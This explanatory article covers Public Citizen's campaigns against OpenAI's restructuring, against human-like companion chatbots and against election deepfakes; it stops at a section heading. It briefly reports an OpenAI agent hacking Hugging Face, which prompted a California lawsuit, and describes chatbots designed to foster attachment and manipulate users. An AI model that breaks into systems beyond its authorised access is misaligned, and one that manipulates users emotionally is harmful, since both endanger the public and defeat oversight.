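# Public Citizen's campaigns on OpenAI's restructuring, election deepfakes and AI harms

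## Public Citizen, its leaders and how it came to work on AI

Public Citizen is an American consumer advocacy group based in Washington, D.C. Ralph Nader, the lawyer and activist, founded it in 1971 and sat on its board until 1980. For most of its history, the group has worked on unsafe drugs and cars, campaign money, trade agreements and access to the courts. It took up AI in 2023 and has since fought the restructuring of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and demanded that OpenAI withdraw its video generator, Sora 2. It has also pressed for rules on election deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that show real people saying or doing things they never said or did. In November 2026, it and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, as Public Citizen announced in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development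 of Advanced AI* (2026).

The group is tiny next to those companies. Its 2024 revenue, for all its causes, was about $19.9 million. It does research, lobbies, files lawsuits and runs public campaigns, and it splits this work between two legal bodies. According to Public Citizen's *About Us* page, the board of the Public Citizen Foundation oversees research and public education, while the board of Public Citizen, Inc. oversees lobbying and organising. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-leaning nonprofits, lists the lobbying body's 2022 revenue as about $8.0 million in its profile *Public Citizen*. The group says it takes no government or corporate money and endorses no candidates. It claimed more than 500,000 members and supporters in 2023 and more than a million by the end of 2025.

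### The people who run the AI campaigns

Robert Weissman, who has led the group since 2009, writes its letters on OpenAI and signed the first in early 2024. Lisa Gilbert joined him as co-president that July. She used to direct Congress Watch, the group's lobbying division, and spoke for Public Citizen's petition asking the Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign finance law, to act on deepfakes.

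Weissman sends his letters to state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, who can sue companies that break consumer protection law. They also supervise charities. A charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors for giving away its property, so that job falls largely to the attorney general. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, which gives these officials authority over it that they lack over most technology companies.

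J.B. Branch signed the Sora 2 letter in 2025 as Big Tech Accountability Advocate. Public Citizen's *Staff* page now lists him as Director of Federal AI Governance and Technology Policy, as does the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard. Ilana Beller is his counterpart for the states, and Public Citizen says she has directly helped pass more than 45 state AI laws. Craig Holman, the Government Affairs Lobbyist, covers elections. According to Public Citizen's *Craig Holman* page, he helped draft the 2007 federal law on lobbying and ethics. Rick Claypool, a research director in the presidents' office, wrote or co-wrote the reports that set out most of the group's thinking on chatbots.

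### How the group entered the field

Branch told Congress in December 2025 that Public Citizen had worked on responsible AI "long before ChatGPT became mainstream". That is generous, since the earliest work Branch cites for it in *From Principles to Policy* (2025) dates from April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In that work, *Sorry in Advance!*, Claypool and Hunt sorted AI's harms into five groups: damage to democracy, consumer fraud and manipulation, inequality, the treatment of workers, and energy use. The title came from Snapchat's launch notice for its chatbot, which warned users that the product made things up and apologised in advance. Claypool and Hunt asked for a pause until government safeguards were in place. They deliberately set aside more speculative dangers, such as AI that kills everyone, though they held that regulation could deal with those too. The 2026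 lawsuit, by contrast, raises bioweapons and cyberattacks. The election work began in the same year as *Sorry in Advance!*, and Public Citizen News (2024) listed five states that had already passed deepfake bills.

In September 2023, Public Citizen published *Chatbots Are Not People* (Claypool, 2023), the report that has had the most lasting influence within the group. It argues that companies choose to make chatbots seem human, and that this choice is itself a hazard. The report explains that developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including conversation, so a model can fill in its side of a dialogue as it would an essay or a love letter. Users see fluent conversation and infer a mind behind it. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT saw people do this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a very simple scripted program.

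Knowing that computers have no feelings does not seem to do much to stop people from treating them as if they did. Claypool describes an experiment, published in 2000, in which people used a computer and then rated it. Those who typed their ratings into the same computer rated it more favorably than those who used another computer or paper, but afterwards they firmly denied believing that computers have feelings. Because users can know that a bot is a machine and still become attached to it, Claypool thinks a label saying "this is a bot" is too little. A 2019 California law already required such labels in sales and political campaigns.

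Claypool lists features that make chatbots seem more human, including the word "I", "um" and other hesitations, emojis, personal opinions, anecdotes, and a human face or voice. Developers can remove any of these, but he argues that many include them because market research links human-like design with more trust, longer use and a greater willingness to buy things or comply with the chatbot's requests. In a 2014 study, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a voice, though it drove no better. He fears that such design will lead to confusion about what the system is, dependence on it, and manipulation by whoever controls it.

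Claypool does not object to every human touch. A satellite navigation device that reads directions aloud is low-risk, because the voice makes it more useful and hardly misleads anyone. Design becomes high-risk when it adds little use but leads people to credit the system with feelings or understanding. His ten proposals follow that line. They include:

- a ban on "counterfeit humans" in commercial transactions;
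- limits on first-person pronouns, emojis and human-like avatars;
- repeated reminders, in place of a single disclosure, that the user is talking to a machine;
- safety tests before release for any system that imitates a social relationship;
- penalties for deceptive use that go as far as a total ban on developing AI.

The evidence is better for some steps than for others. Experiments show that people treat machines socially and trust the human-like ones more, although most of that research, as Claypool says, predates modern chatbots. His evidence of serious harm was mainly individual cases, such as a Belgian man who killed himself after weeks of exchanges with a chatbot. Such cases can show that serious harm is possible, but not how often it happens or how much the human-like design contributed. He also cites a study in which people who wrote essays with a biased AI assistant were twice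 as likely to take its side. But the assistant influenced them by suggesting text, so the study only weakly supports a claim about machines that pose as people.

### Children and companion chatbots

Public Citizen repeated the argument as new products came out. In 2024 it urged OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT's voice mode. That October the New York Times reported the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become deeply attached to a Character.ai chatbot. In a Public Citizen statement issued the same day, *Addictive and Abusive Human-Like Chatbots Pose Deadly Threat to Users*, Claypool called the case a devastating example of what he had warned about a year earlier.

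By 2026 Public Citizen's AI work had narrowed to children, and its demand had become stronger. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, Claypool (2026) calls AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or lover, "unsafe and defective" as substitutes for human relationships, above all for minors. He cites a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 American teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense. Over half used such products at least a few times a month, and 31 percent found the exchanges at least as satisfying as those with real friends.

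Claypool fairly includes evidence that chatbots can help. He reports a survey of 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, 3 percent of whom credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts, and a Harvard Business School study in which short sessions over a week relieved loneliness. He contrasts these with a four-week study by OpenAI and MIT of nearly 1,000 people, in which those who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and saw less of other people. Claypool takes this as a sign that relying on chatbots makes loneliness worse. That may be true, but lonely people may also use chatbots more, and the association he quotes does not distinguish between the two explanations.

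The report ends with a model law for state legislatures. It would bar companies from offering minors any chatbot with "human-like features", which it defines as conduct that would lead a reasonable person to think the system conveys humanity, sentience, emotions or desires, or that seeks an emotional relationship with the user. Impersonating a real person also counts, but generic politeness does not. Companies would have to check users' ages and could not offer companion products to minors at all, with a narrow exception for therapy chatbots that a licensed professional prescribes and monitors. An attorney general could seek up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, and families could sue for at least $100 per incident. A closing note advises lawmakers to phase the rules in, because a child who depends on a chatbot may be at risk if it suddenly disappears.

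Results so far are mixed. Forty-four attorneys general have warned thirteen AI companies that they will be held accountable for harm to children, and Character.ai announced a ban on users under 18. But California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on companion chatbots for children, and Claypool considers the veto an early win for the industry.

### Counting the lobbyists

Public Citizen counts AI lobbyists to explain why Congress has passed so little. Its first count, published in May 2024, showed that the number of lobbyists hired for AI issues roughly doubled, from 1,552 in 2022 to more than 3,000 in 2023, as The Hill reported. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) contains the second count and the group's best-known figure on AI, that one in four federal lobbyists now works on it. In 2025, 3,570 of 13,699 federal lobbyists, or 26 percent, reported AI issues. The share had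 stayed at 10 or 11 percent from 2020 to 2022, then climbed to 17 percent in 2023 and 24 percent in 2024.

The count of lobbyists working on AI uses a loose definition. Tanglis and O'Grady searched the disclosures that lobbyists file with the House of Representatives for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms. One mention in one filing puts a lobbyist in the count for the whole year, even if AI was only a single line under "taxes". The legal threshold for being a lobbyist is higher, but the lobbying can be on any subject. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a report by Congress's audit office, defines a lobbyist as someone who, over three months, makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for a client on lobbying.

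The method also misses people. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that it does not count someone who lobbies for data centres but writes "energy infrastructure" on the form. On the LessWrong forum, in *Fergus Argyll's Shortform*, Argyll doubted that 11 percent of lobbyists could have been working on AI in the year GPT-4 came out. Argyll has the year wrong, as Tanglis and O'Grady give 11 percent for 2022 and 17 percent for 2023. But the doubt is reasonable, because some of the rise must come from filers who began to write "AI" instead of "technology".

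AI lobbying, counted as pairings of one lobbyist with one client, grew from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Companies or their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 2025 total. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists reporting AI issues, and Microsoft had 63. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, more than six times Public Citizen's total revenue in 2024.

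Tanglis and O'Grady go further and write that the surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their data can't establish that, because disclosure forms do not require lobbyists to say which side they took. Congress also rejected the industry's biggest request of 2025, a federal law that would preempt, or override, state laws on AI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt, through a defence bill, failed in December.

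### What the group wants from the law, and the case against it

Public Citizen treats AI as a consumer product, like a drug or a car, and holds that the maker should have to show it is safe before the public gets it. In its recommendations on generative AI, it asks for an extended pause and, whether or not there is a pause, a new federal agency with at least 2,500 staff. Developers of certain systems, including large language models, would need a licence before training a model and before releasing it. The agency could revoke licences and impose fines, but it could not displace state enforcement. People harmed by a company's breach of the rules could sue for compensation. Branch describes the federal role as a floor that states may build on.

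Public Citizen does not accept company promises as a substitute for regulation. In an April 2023 statement, it said nothing in history suggested that corporations could eliminate the known risks through self-regulation. Branch cites social media, where Congress deferred to the industry's expertise and the harms came anyway. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* offers some independent support, concluding that voluntary commitments by social media companies had largely failed to address harms. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a public letter warning about AI. Public Citizen's reply, *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, accused them of fighting safeguards at the same time.

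The chief objection is that such rules would hold back useful products. Public Citizen concedes that generative AI may bring significant benefits, but argues that the drawbacks of delay do not compare with risks that may be impossible to undo. It quantifies neither, so its argument will mostly persuade people who already think the risks are high. The Virginia report is more cautious, weighing the harm from doing nothing against the danger of enacting untested rules while the evidence is still coming in.

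A version of the same objection is that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over rivals. Branch told Congress that this is a false choice, and that the lack of guardrails in earlier technological revolutions, from railroads to pharmaceuticals, had multiplied harms without speeding up progress. In Public Citizen News' *Get to Know J.B. Branch* (2026), he added that many economies with AI rules, none of which he named, were doing as well as the American one or better.

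Another worry is that licences favour large firms, which can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than start-ups. Public Citizen would forbid dominant technology companies to buy AI start-ups or to use AI tools to extend their market power unfairly, and Claypool wants simple, bright-line rules, which ought to be cheaper to follow than vague ones. These measures would restrain large firms but would not make a licence cheaper for a newcomer. The group's proposal assigns licences by type of technology and does not mention a developer's size.

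## The letters to the attorneys general on OpenAI's restructuring

Licences and a new federal agency would need an act of Congress, but the states could already apply their charity laws to OpenAI, because a charity controlled the company. Between January 2024 and September 2025, Weissman wrote six letters asking state officials to use those laws. The first four went to Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The last two went to both Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where the founders had incorporated OpenAI.

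### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI's founders set up the charity, OpenAI, Inc., in 2015 to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By 2018 the board had realised that donations would never pay for the computing, so in 2019 it created a business under the charity to raise money from investors. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Bonta, says that GPT-3 took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

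Under the unusual terms those investors accepted, the charity fully controlled the business, and the business's duty to its mission came before any duty to make a profit. The terms also capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their stake, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion, and anything above that went to the charity. OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds. The charity's claim to the excess would be worth little if OpenAI did moderately well, but a great deal if AGI proved highly profitable.

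### The case for dissolving the charity

Weissman's *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*, dated 9 January 2024, urged Bonta to investigate whether to seek the charity's dissolution. The argument runs as follows:

1. A charity holds its assets in trust for its stated purpose, as the California Supreme Court ruled in 1953.
2. If a charity fails to carry out that purpose, section 6510 of the California Corporations Code lets the attorney general sue to dissolve it.
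3. OpenAI Nonprofit has failed, because the reversal of Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023 shows that the business controls the charity.
4. The state should therefore dissolve it and give the value of its assets, including its control of the business, to independent charities.

Weissman cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary. The state required it to distribute all its charitable assets, more than $3.2 billion, to health care foundations.

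California probably could not have used Section 6510 to dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit. The agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) later signed with OpenAI treats the charity as a "foreign" nonprofit, meaning one from another state. A state cannot normally dissolve another state's corporations, though it can supervise the charitable assets they hold within its borders. Weissman's letter of 17 December 2024, Public Citizen's *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, largely fixed this problem by bringing in Delaware, whose attorney general can ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing or misusing its powers.

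### Did the business control the charity?

In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire him and all OpenAI's employees. The dismissal was endangering a planned sale of employees' shares, and they threatened to resign en masse. Within four days the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Directors who had reportedly voted against him left, and Microsoft got an observer's seat on the board. Weissman concluded that the business had won a fight with the charity.

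OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that virtually all employees had supported Altman and that there was "zero support" for the idea that they did so for money. Microsoft's observer had no vote and gave up the seat in July 2024. The charity had since added five independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

The episode shows that the board could not use its most important power when the staff and the main investor were against it, but not why the board gave way. A charity that exists to build safe AGI can do very little if its whole workforce leaves for Microsoft, so directors who cared only about the mission might have taken Altman back too.

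The new board's later conduct is better evidence, and Weissman collected it in subsequent letters. In March 2024, Weissman's *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status* reported that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund that OpenAI managed but had not invested in. Altman gave up ownership that month. Weissman's (2024) *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General* added that both leaders of the long-term safety team had resigned and that OpenAI had then disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same letter listed Altman's outside interests, including Helion, a fusion company he chaired, which was in talks to sell OpenAI electricity. Altman had reportedly recused himself from those talks.

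None of this shows that the business directs the charity. Most of it is also consistent with a board that sincerely believes OpenAI must sell products to stay at the frontier, which is roughly what its lawyers say. Some of it even suggests that the old board's control was weak well before the November crisis. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

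Still, OpenAI has not answered Weissman's fair point, made in December 2024, that there was virtually no evidence of the new board putting its mission ahead of market share. The lawyers' 13-page letter lists new policies and committees but gives no example of the board overruling the business. Boards may do that in private, so the lack of an example proves little by itself, but an attorney general could demand the records. On this point, the January 2024 request for an investigation was stronger than the request for dissolution.

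### What the charity was giving up

The charity's tax filing for 2022 showed assets of about $18.5 million, while a sale of employee shares in late 2023 valued the business it controlled at $86 billion. By September 2024 OpenAI was reportedly planning to end the charity's control of the business. A buyer normally pays extra for the power to run a company, beyond the value of its shares, and Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, dated 30 September 2024, puts this control premium at 20 to 30 percent of the company's value. At OpenAI's valuation of $150 billion, the premium would be $30 billion to $45 billion.

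Weissman thought even that might be too low, since the new owners would also be free to put profit first. He wanted a separate payment for the lost profit cap. However, investors had reportedly made their money conditional on ending both the cap and the charity's control. If the $150 billion base already reflected those changes, it included the control premium, and the same percentages give about $25 billion to $35 billion.

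In the December 2024 letter, which addressed who should be paid, Weissman argued that the charity could not bargain at arm's length with its own business because Altman sat on the charity's board and ran the company. The charity also seemed to have accepted the investors' terms before settling a price. Ten days later, OpenAI confirmed its restructuring plan. In Public Citizen's *OpenAI Restructuring Plan Must Require Payback of Assets' Value to Independent Charity*, Weissman added that the attorneys general should set the amount without relying on advisers OpenAI had chosen.

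In May 2025, OpenAI revised its plan: the charity would keep control and receive shares, and the cap on investors' profits would be removed. Public Citizen rejected this as the failed status quo, and guessed that a fair payment for full independence was now close to $100 billion.

On 11 September OpenAI announced a $100 billion stake for the charity. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent the next day, offers a test of whether that was enough. By this test, the charity should get at least the difference between OpenAI's estimated value of $500 billion and what the company would be worth with the profit cap still in place. The stake is therefore enough only if OpenAI would have been worth at least $400 billion with the cap.

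Weissman did not estimate that figure, but wrote that the rise from $86 billion to $500 billion seemed to come largely from the change in structure. If "largely" means more than half, the charity was due over $207 billion. His claim seems too strong, since ChatGPT had more than 500 million users by then and its growth must explain much of the rise. But the test is too easy for OpenAI to pass. OpenAI's lawyers said the new shares would replace all the charity's economic interests, including a capped stake it had received in 2019, so only part of the $100 billion was payment for the lost cap.

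### Who would own AGI

In the September 2024 letter, Weissman also proposed that OpenAI pay for an independent expert board that would report to California's attorney general. The board would define AGI, and OpenAI would report to it twice a year on its progress toward AGI. Weissman saw a strong case for transferring the technology entirely to the State of California once the board decided that OpenAI had built AGI. The state would then manage and license it for humanity's benefit. At a minimum, OpenAI would license it free of charge to California and the federal government, which could relicense it to users able to guarantee its safe use.

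The idea follows from the charity's purpose. OpenAI had promised to prevent AGI from concentrating power, and a for-profit monopoly on AGI would concentrate it. Weissman meant the terms as a condition of approving the conversion, so California could have bargained for them without new legislation. But he himself called the plan "unorthodox and complicated," and he did not explain how a state government would secure or run such a system or check a licensee's guarantee of safety.

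### Other petitioners and OpenAI's defence

Public Citizen thought the nonprofit was beyond saving and wanted it dissolved, but most other critics wanted something different. Not For Private Gain, an open letter signed by former OpenAI employees including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, asked regulators to halt the plan and keep the nonprofit in control, Fortune reported.

KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* describes a petition in which more than 50 California labour and nonprofit groups asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The petition came closer to Public Citizen's position because it also asked for those assets to go to charities independent of OpenAI.

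OpenAI's rivals also opposed the conversion, for their own reasons. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta had urged Bonta to stop it. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now had a competing AI company, sued OpenAI, and Weissman's March 2024 letter drew on the complaint. According to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025), Bonta's office declined to join the case and then refused to reconsider.

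In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers answered the California coalition in a letter, much of which also applies to Public Citizen. They wrote that the charity would stay in control, so OpenAI was planning no conversion and there was no change of control to price. They said the health care cases did not apply because they rested on a statute about health facilities. On the claim that assets had been diverted, they said that the charity had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019, according to an independent valuation. They added that many investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure, and that without their money AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

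The point about control answers the demand for a control premium well, because that demand made sense only while OpenAI planned to end the charity's control. The answer on Blue Cross is weaker, because charities of every kind hold their assets in trust, even if the health statute may not apply to OpenAI. None of this addresses Weissman's complaint that the charity's control existed only on paper.

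### The October 2025 agreements

Both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the foundation's stake in the business at about $130 billion and said the stake would grow if the company reached a valuation milestone. It also announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", meaning protection against AI's risks.

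California's agreement and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out the conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.
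- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.
- Senior company staff will be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

These are real powers, with limits. Outside safety and security, the company's directors still balance the mission against shareholders' interests. California's 21 days give it time to object or sue but no veto. Public Citizen's own demands fared poorly:

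| Public Citizen's demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Dissolve the charity | Refused |
| Pay an independent charity | Refused; the Foundation got the shares |
| Pay for the lost profit cap | Partly met, through the $130 billion stake |
| Pay a control premium | Not paid, as the Foundation kept control |
| Do not rely on OpenAI's advisers for the valuation | Met in Delaware, which hired the bank Moelis |
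| Create a state expert board on AGI, with a transfer or licence | Absent from both agreements |

By Weissman's test, $130 billion is enough if OpenAI would have been worth at least $370 billion with the cap. The charity got 26 percent of the company, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought a fair deal would have left it with over half. OpenAI has now agreed to an expert panel on AGI, but only in its contract with Microsoft. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) explains that the panel's job is to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, which affects how long Microsoft keeps certain rights.

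It is hard to say how much the letters influenced any of this. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before Weissman first wrote to her, and says news of OpenAI's plans prompted it.

In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'*, Weissman again called for dissolution. He predicted that the Foundation would act like a corporate foundation, which might do some good work but would never act against OpenAI's business interests. He also expected it to vote its shares with management, shielding the company's leaders from other shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) was more positive, calling the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

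### The deal a year later

Critics had worried that the same people would sit on both boards. Delaware's conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not also on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed a second such director, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the Foundation's safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. California's stricter wording requires one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, which, read literally, means someone who was already a director in October 2025.

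The appointment also partly addresses Weissman's complaint in December 2024 that only one director had expertise in AI ethics and safety. But Christiano (2026) did not endorse OpenAI, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

California, which had been supervising OpenAI, has now sued it. Bonta opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading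 and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. If that is right, it supports Weissman's prediction that the Foundation would not use its power, because its safety committee is supposed to oversee the development of OpenAI's models as well as their release.

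## The campaign for rules on election deepfakes

Public Citizen's letters on OpenAI asked state officials to apply charity law to an AI company. Similarly, it asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to apply an existing ban on campaign fraud to election deepfakes. Congress wrote that ban long before voice cloning was possible. The FEC has six seats, split between the parties, and needs four votes to act.

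### Two petitions to the FEC

The FEC received the first request, Public Citizen's *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against 'Fraudulent Misrepresentation' Applies*, on 16 May 2023. Weissman and Holman, who signed it, warned that a candidate could fake a video of a rival taking a bribe and release it too close to an election for voters to learn the truth. On 22 June the commissioners split 3–3 along party lines on whether to invite public comments, so the petition went no further. Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, said the FEC could act only when a campaign "fraudulently misrepresents itself as acting on behalf of any other candidate", Gersony (2023) reported in *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content*. The petition had also quoted the statute without naming a regulation for the FEC to amend, and the Republicans complained about this omission, according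 to Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition*.

Public Citizen filed again on 13 July. The new petition named the regulation, 11 CFR 110.16, and explained why the FEC had the power to act. Gilbert told Roll Call that it had this power "without question". On 10 August the commissioners voted unanimously to take comments, and more than 2,000 arrived. The vote did not commit them to act, since the Federal Election Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2023) put off any judgement on the merits until the comment period had closed.

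### What counts as speaking for a rival

The federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation has two parts. The first bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently posing as speaking or acting for a rival candidate or party on a matter that damages the rival. The second bars anyone from posing as acting for a candidate or party to raise money. Public Citizen wanted the FEC's regulation to make clear that the first part covers deliberately false AI content from candidates or their agents. Its proposal would have exempted parody, and any ad that clearly disclosed that AI had made the content and that the events were not real.

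Suppose Adams is running for Congress against Baker. Adams's campaign airs a radio ad that uses a clone of Baker's voice to fake a promise to abolish Social Security. The ad ends with the usual notice that Adams's campaign paid for it.

Public Citizen considers the ad illegal because Adams fabricated Baker's words, and so spoke "for" Baker, to deceive voters and hurt Baker. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, disagreed. In the *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*, he argues that the offence is lying about who is behind a message, and that the notice at the end of Adams's ad truthfully identifies who is behind it. He thinks a fabricated quotation is closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

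The FEC's past decisions mostly support him. In 1993 it found no violation in a satirical mailer that attributed made-up statements to a candidate, because the mailer named its real source. After the 2000 election, it found reason to believe that a Republican campaign in California had broken the law by sending a letter attacking its Democratic opponent under the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats. The campaign had put its own name only on the back flap of the envelope, in very small print.

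| Where Baker's cloned voice appears | Public Citizen's reading | Cooksey's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Adams's ad, with a notice that Adams paid for it | Illegal | Generally legal |
| The same ad, with a clear AI label as well | Legal | Generally legal |
| A call from Adams's campaign that poses as Baker's own | Illegal | Illegal |
| An outside group's ad that does not ask for money | Not covered | Not covered |

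Cooksey's reading fits the statute's wording better. The statute forbids a candidate from misrepresenting "himself" as speaking for a rival, but Adams has misrepresented Baker. Public Citizen has a better case against clips with no visible sponsor, where voters hear someone claiming to be Baker and have no indication that the claim is false.

In June 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign released a video with AI-made images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist whom many Republicans disliked. Public Citizen cited the video as a reason to write a rule. The Republican National Committee told the FEC that the images were legal as long as the DeSantis campaign did not claim to be acting for Trump, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*.

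On either reading, the law would not stop an outside group from running Adams's ad, because the part about rivals binds only candidates and their agents. The group would break the law only if it pretended to act for a candidate or party to raise money. Public Citizen conceded this to the FEC in October 2023. So even if its campaign had fully succeeded, some of the biggest political advertisers could still have run the same fakes.

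### The interpretive rule

On 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, the FEC voted not to write a new regulation. It instead issued an interpretive rule by a vote of 5 to 1, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, a notice from the AAPC, the political consultants' trade association. Under the FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), the ban applies whatever technology a candidate uses, whether AI, a forged signature or a doctored document. The rule binds neither the FEC nor the public. It also leaves open whether the ban covers Adams's ad, because it does not settle whether faking a rival's words amounts to speaking for the rival.

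Cooksey's main reason for refusing a full regulation was that Congress had given the FEC no general power over deceptive ads. He thought several pending bills to grant that power confirmed this. He also said that the FEC lacked technical expertise and had not yet considered a single enforcement matter involving AI, so it would do better to judge cases as they came up. He expected courts to treat a ban as an unconstitutional restriction on political speech. It was reasonable to cite the scarcity of examples in 2024, but there have been plenty in the 2026 midterms. His point about authority still stands, because Congress has not passed those bills.

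Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, accepted that the statute was limited. But she thought the FEC could have had a rule ready for the 2024 election if it had moved faster, The Regulatory Review reported. It could at least have explained how to identify fraudulent misrepresentation, what difference a disclaimer makes and whether a deepfake must be deliberately deceptive to break the law. Adams's case depends on those questions. Two other Democrats, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), were happier with the result. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, they called the rule an important bipartisan step that provided clarity before the election.

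Weissman had already dismissed the draft in Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, calling it "a resolution of a question that was never in doubt". That seems right, since the dispute was over what the statute forbids, not whether it makes an exception for AI. But Weissman was somewhat comforted that the draft left the main question open, and said Public Citizen would ask the FEC to rule against deepfakes when suitable examples appeared.

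### From five states to thirty-one

After the June 2023 deadlock, Weissman called on Congress and the states to act, as Common Dreams reported in *'Shocking Failure': Watchdog Slams FEC's Refusal to Ban or Regulate Political Deepfakes* (2023). The states moved faster than Congress. Public Citizen promoted a model bill, and in November 2023 it launched an online tracker of state bills that would ban political deepfakes or require labels on them. By then, five states had such laws: California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington.

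Ten more states followed in the first months of 2024, according to a Public Citizen release that RNA News reposted as *15 states enact laws to regulate AI deepfakes in elections* (2024). Montana became the 25th in May 2025, as Public Citizen announced in *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. A year later, Public Citizen wrote about Maryland in *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Louisiana, whose governor had vetoed two bills in 2024, passed a law in June 2026.

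The version of Public Citizen's *Tracker* dated 9 November 2026 lists enacted laws in 33 states. A court has struck down Hawaii's law, and Massachusetts' expired in February 2025, which leaves 31. That count is still slightly too high, because the tracker marks Hawaii's law as struck down but not the two California laws that a federal judge threw out in 2025. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), using figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures, counted 29 states with laws in effect in August.

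It is hard to tell how much of this legislation resulted from Public Citizen's campaign. California and Texas passed their first laws in 2019, four years before the campaign began. The rush of early 2024 came as a presidential election approached, which gave legislators good reason to act without prompting.

### Bans and labels

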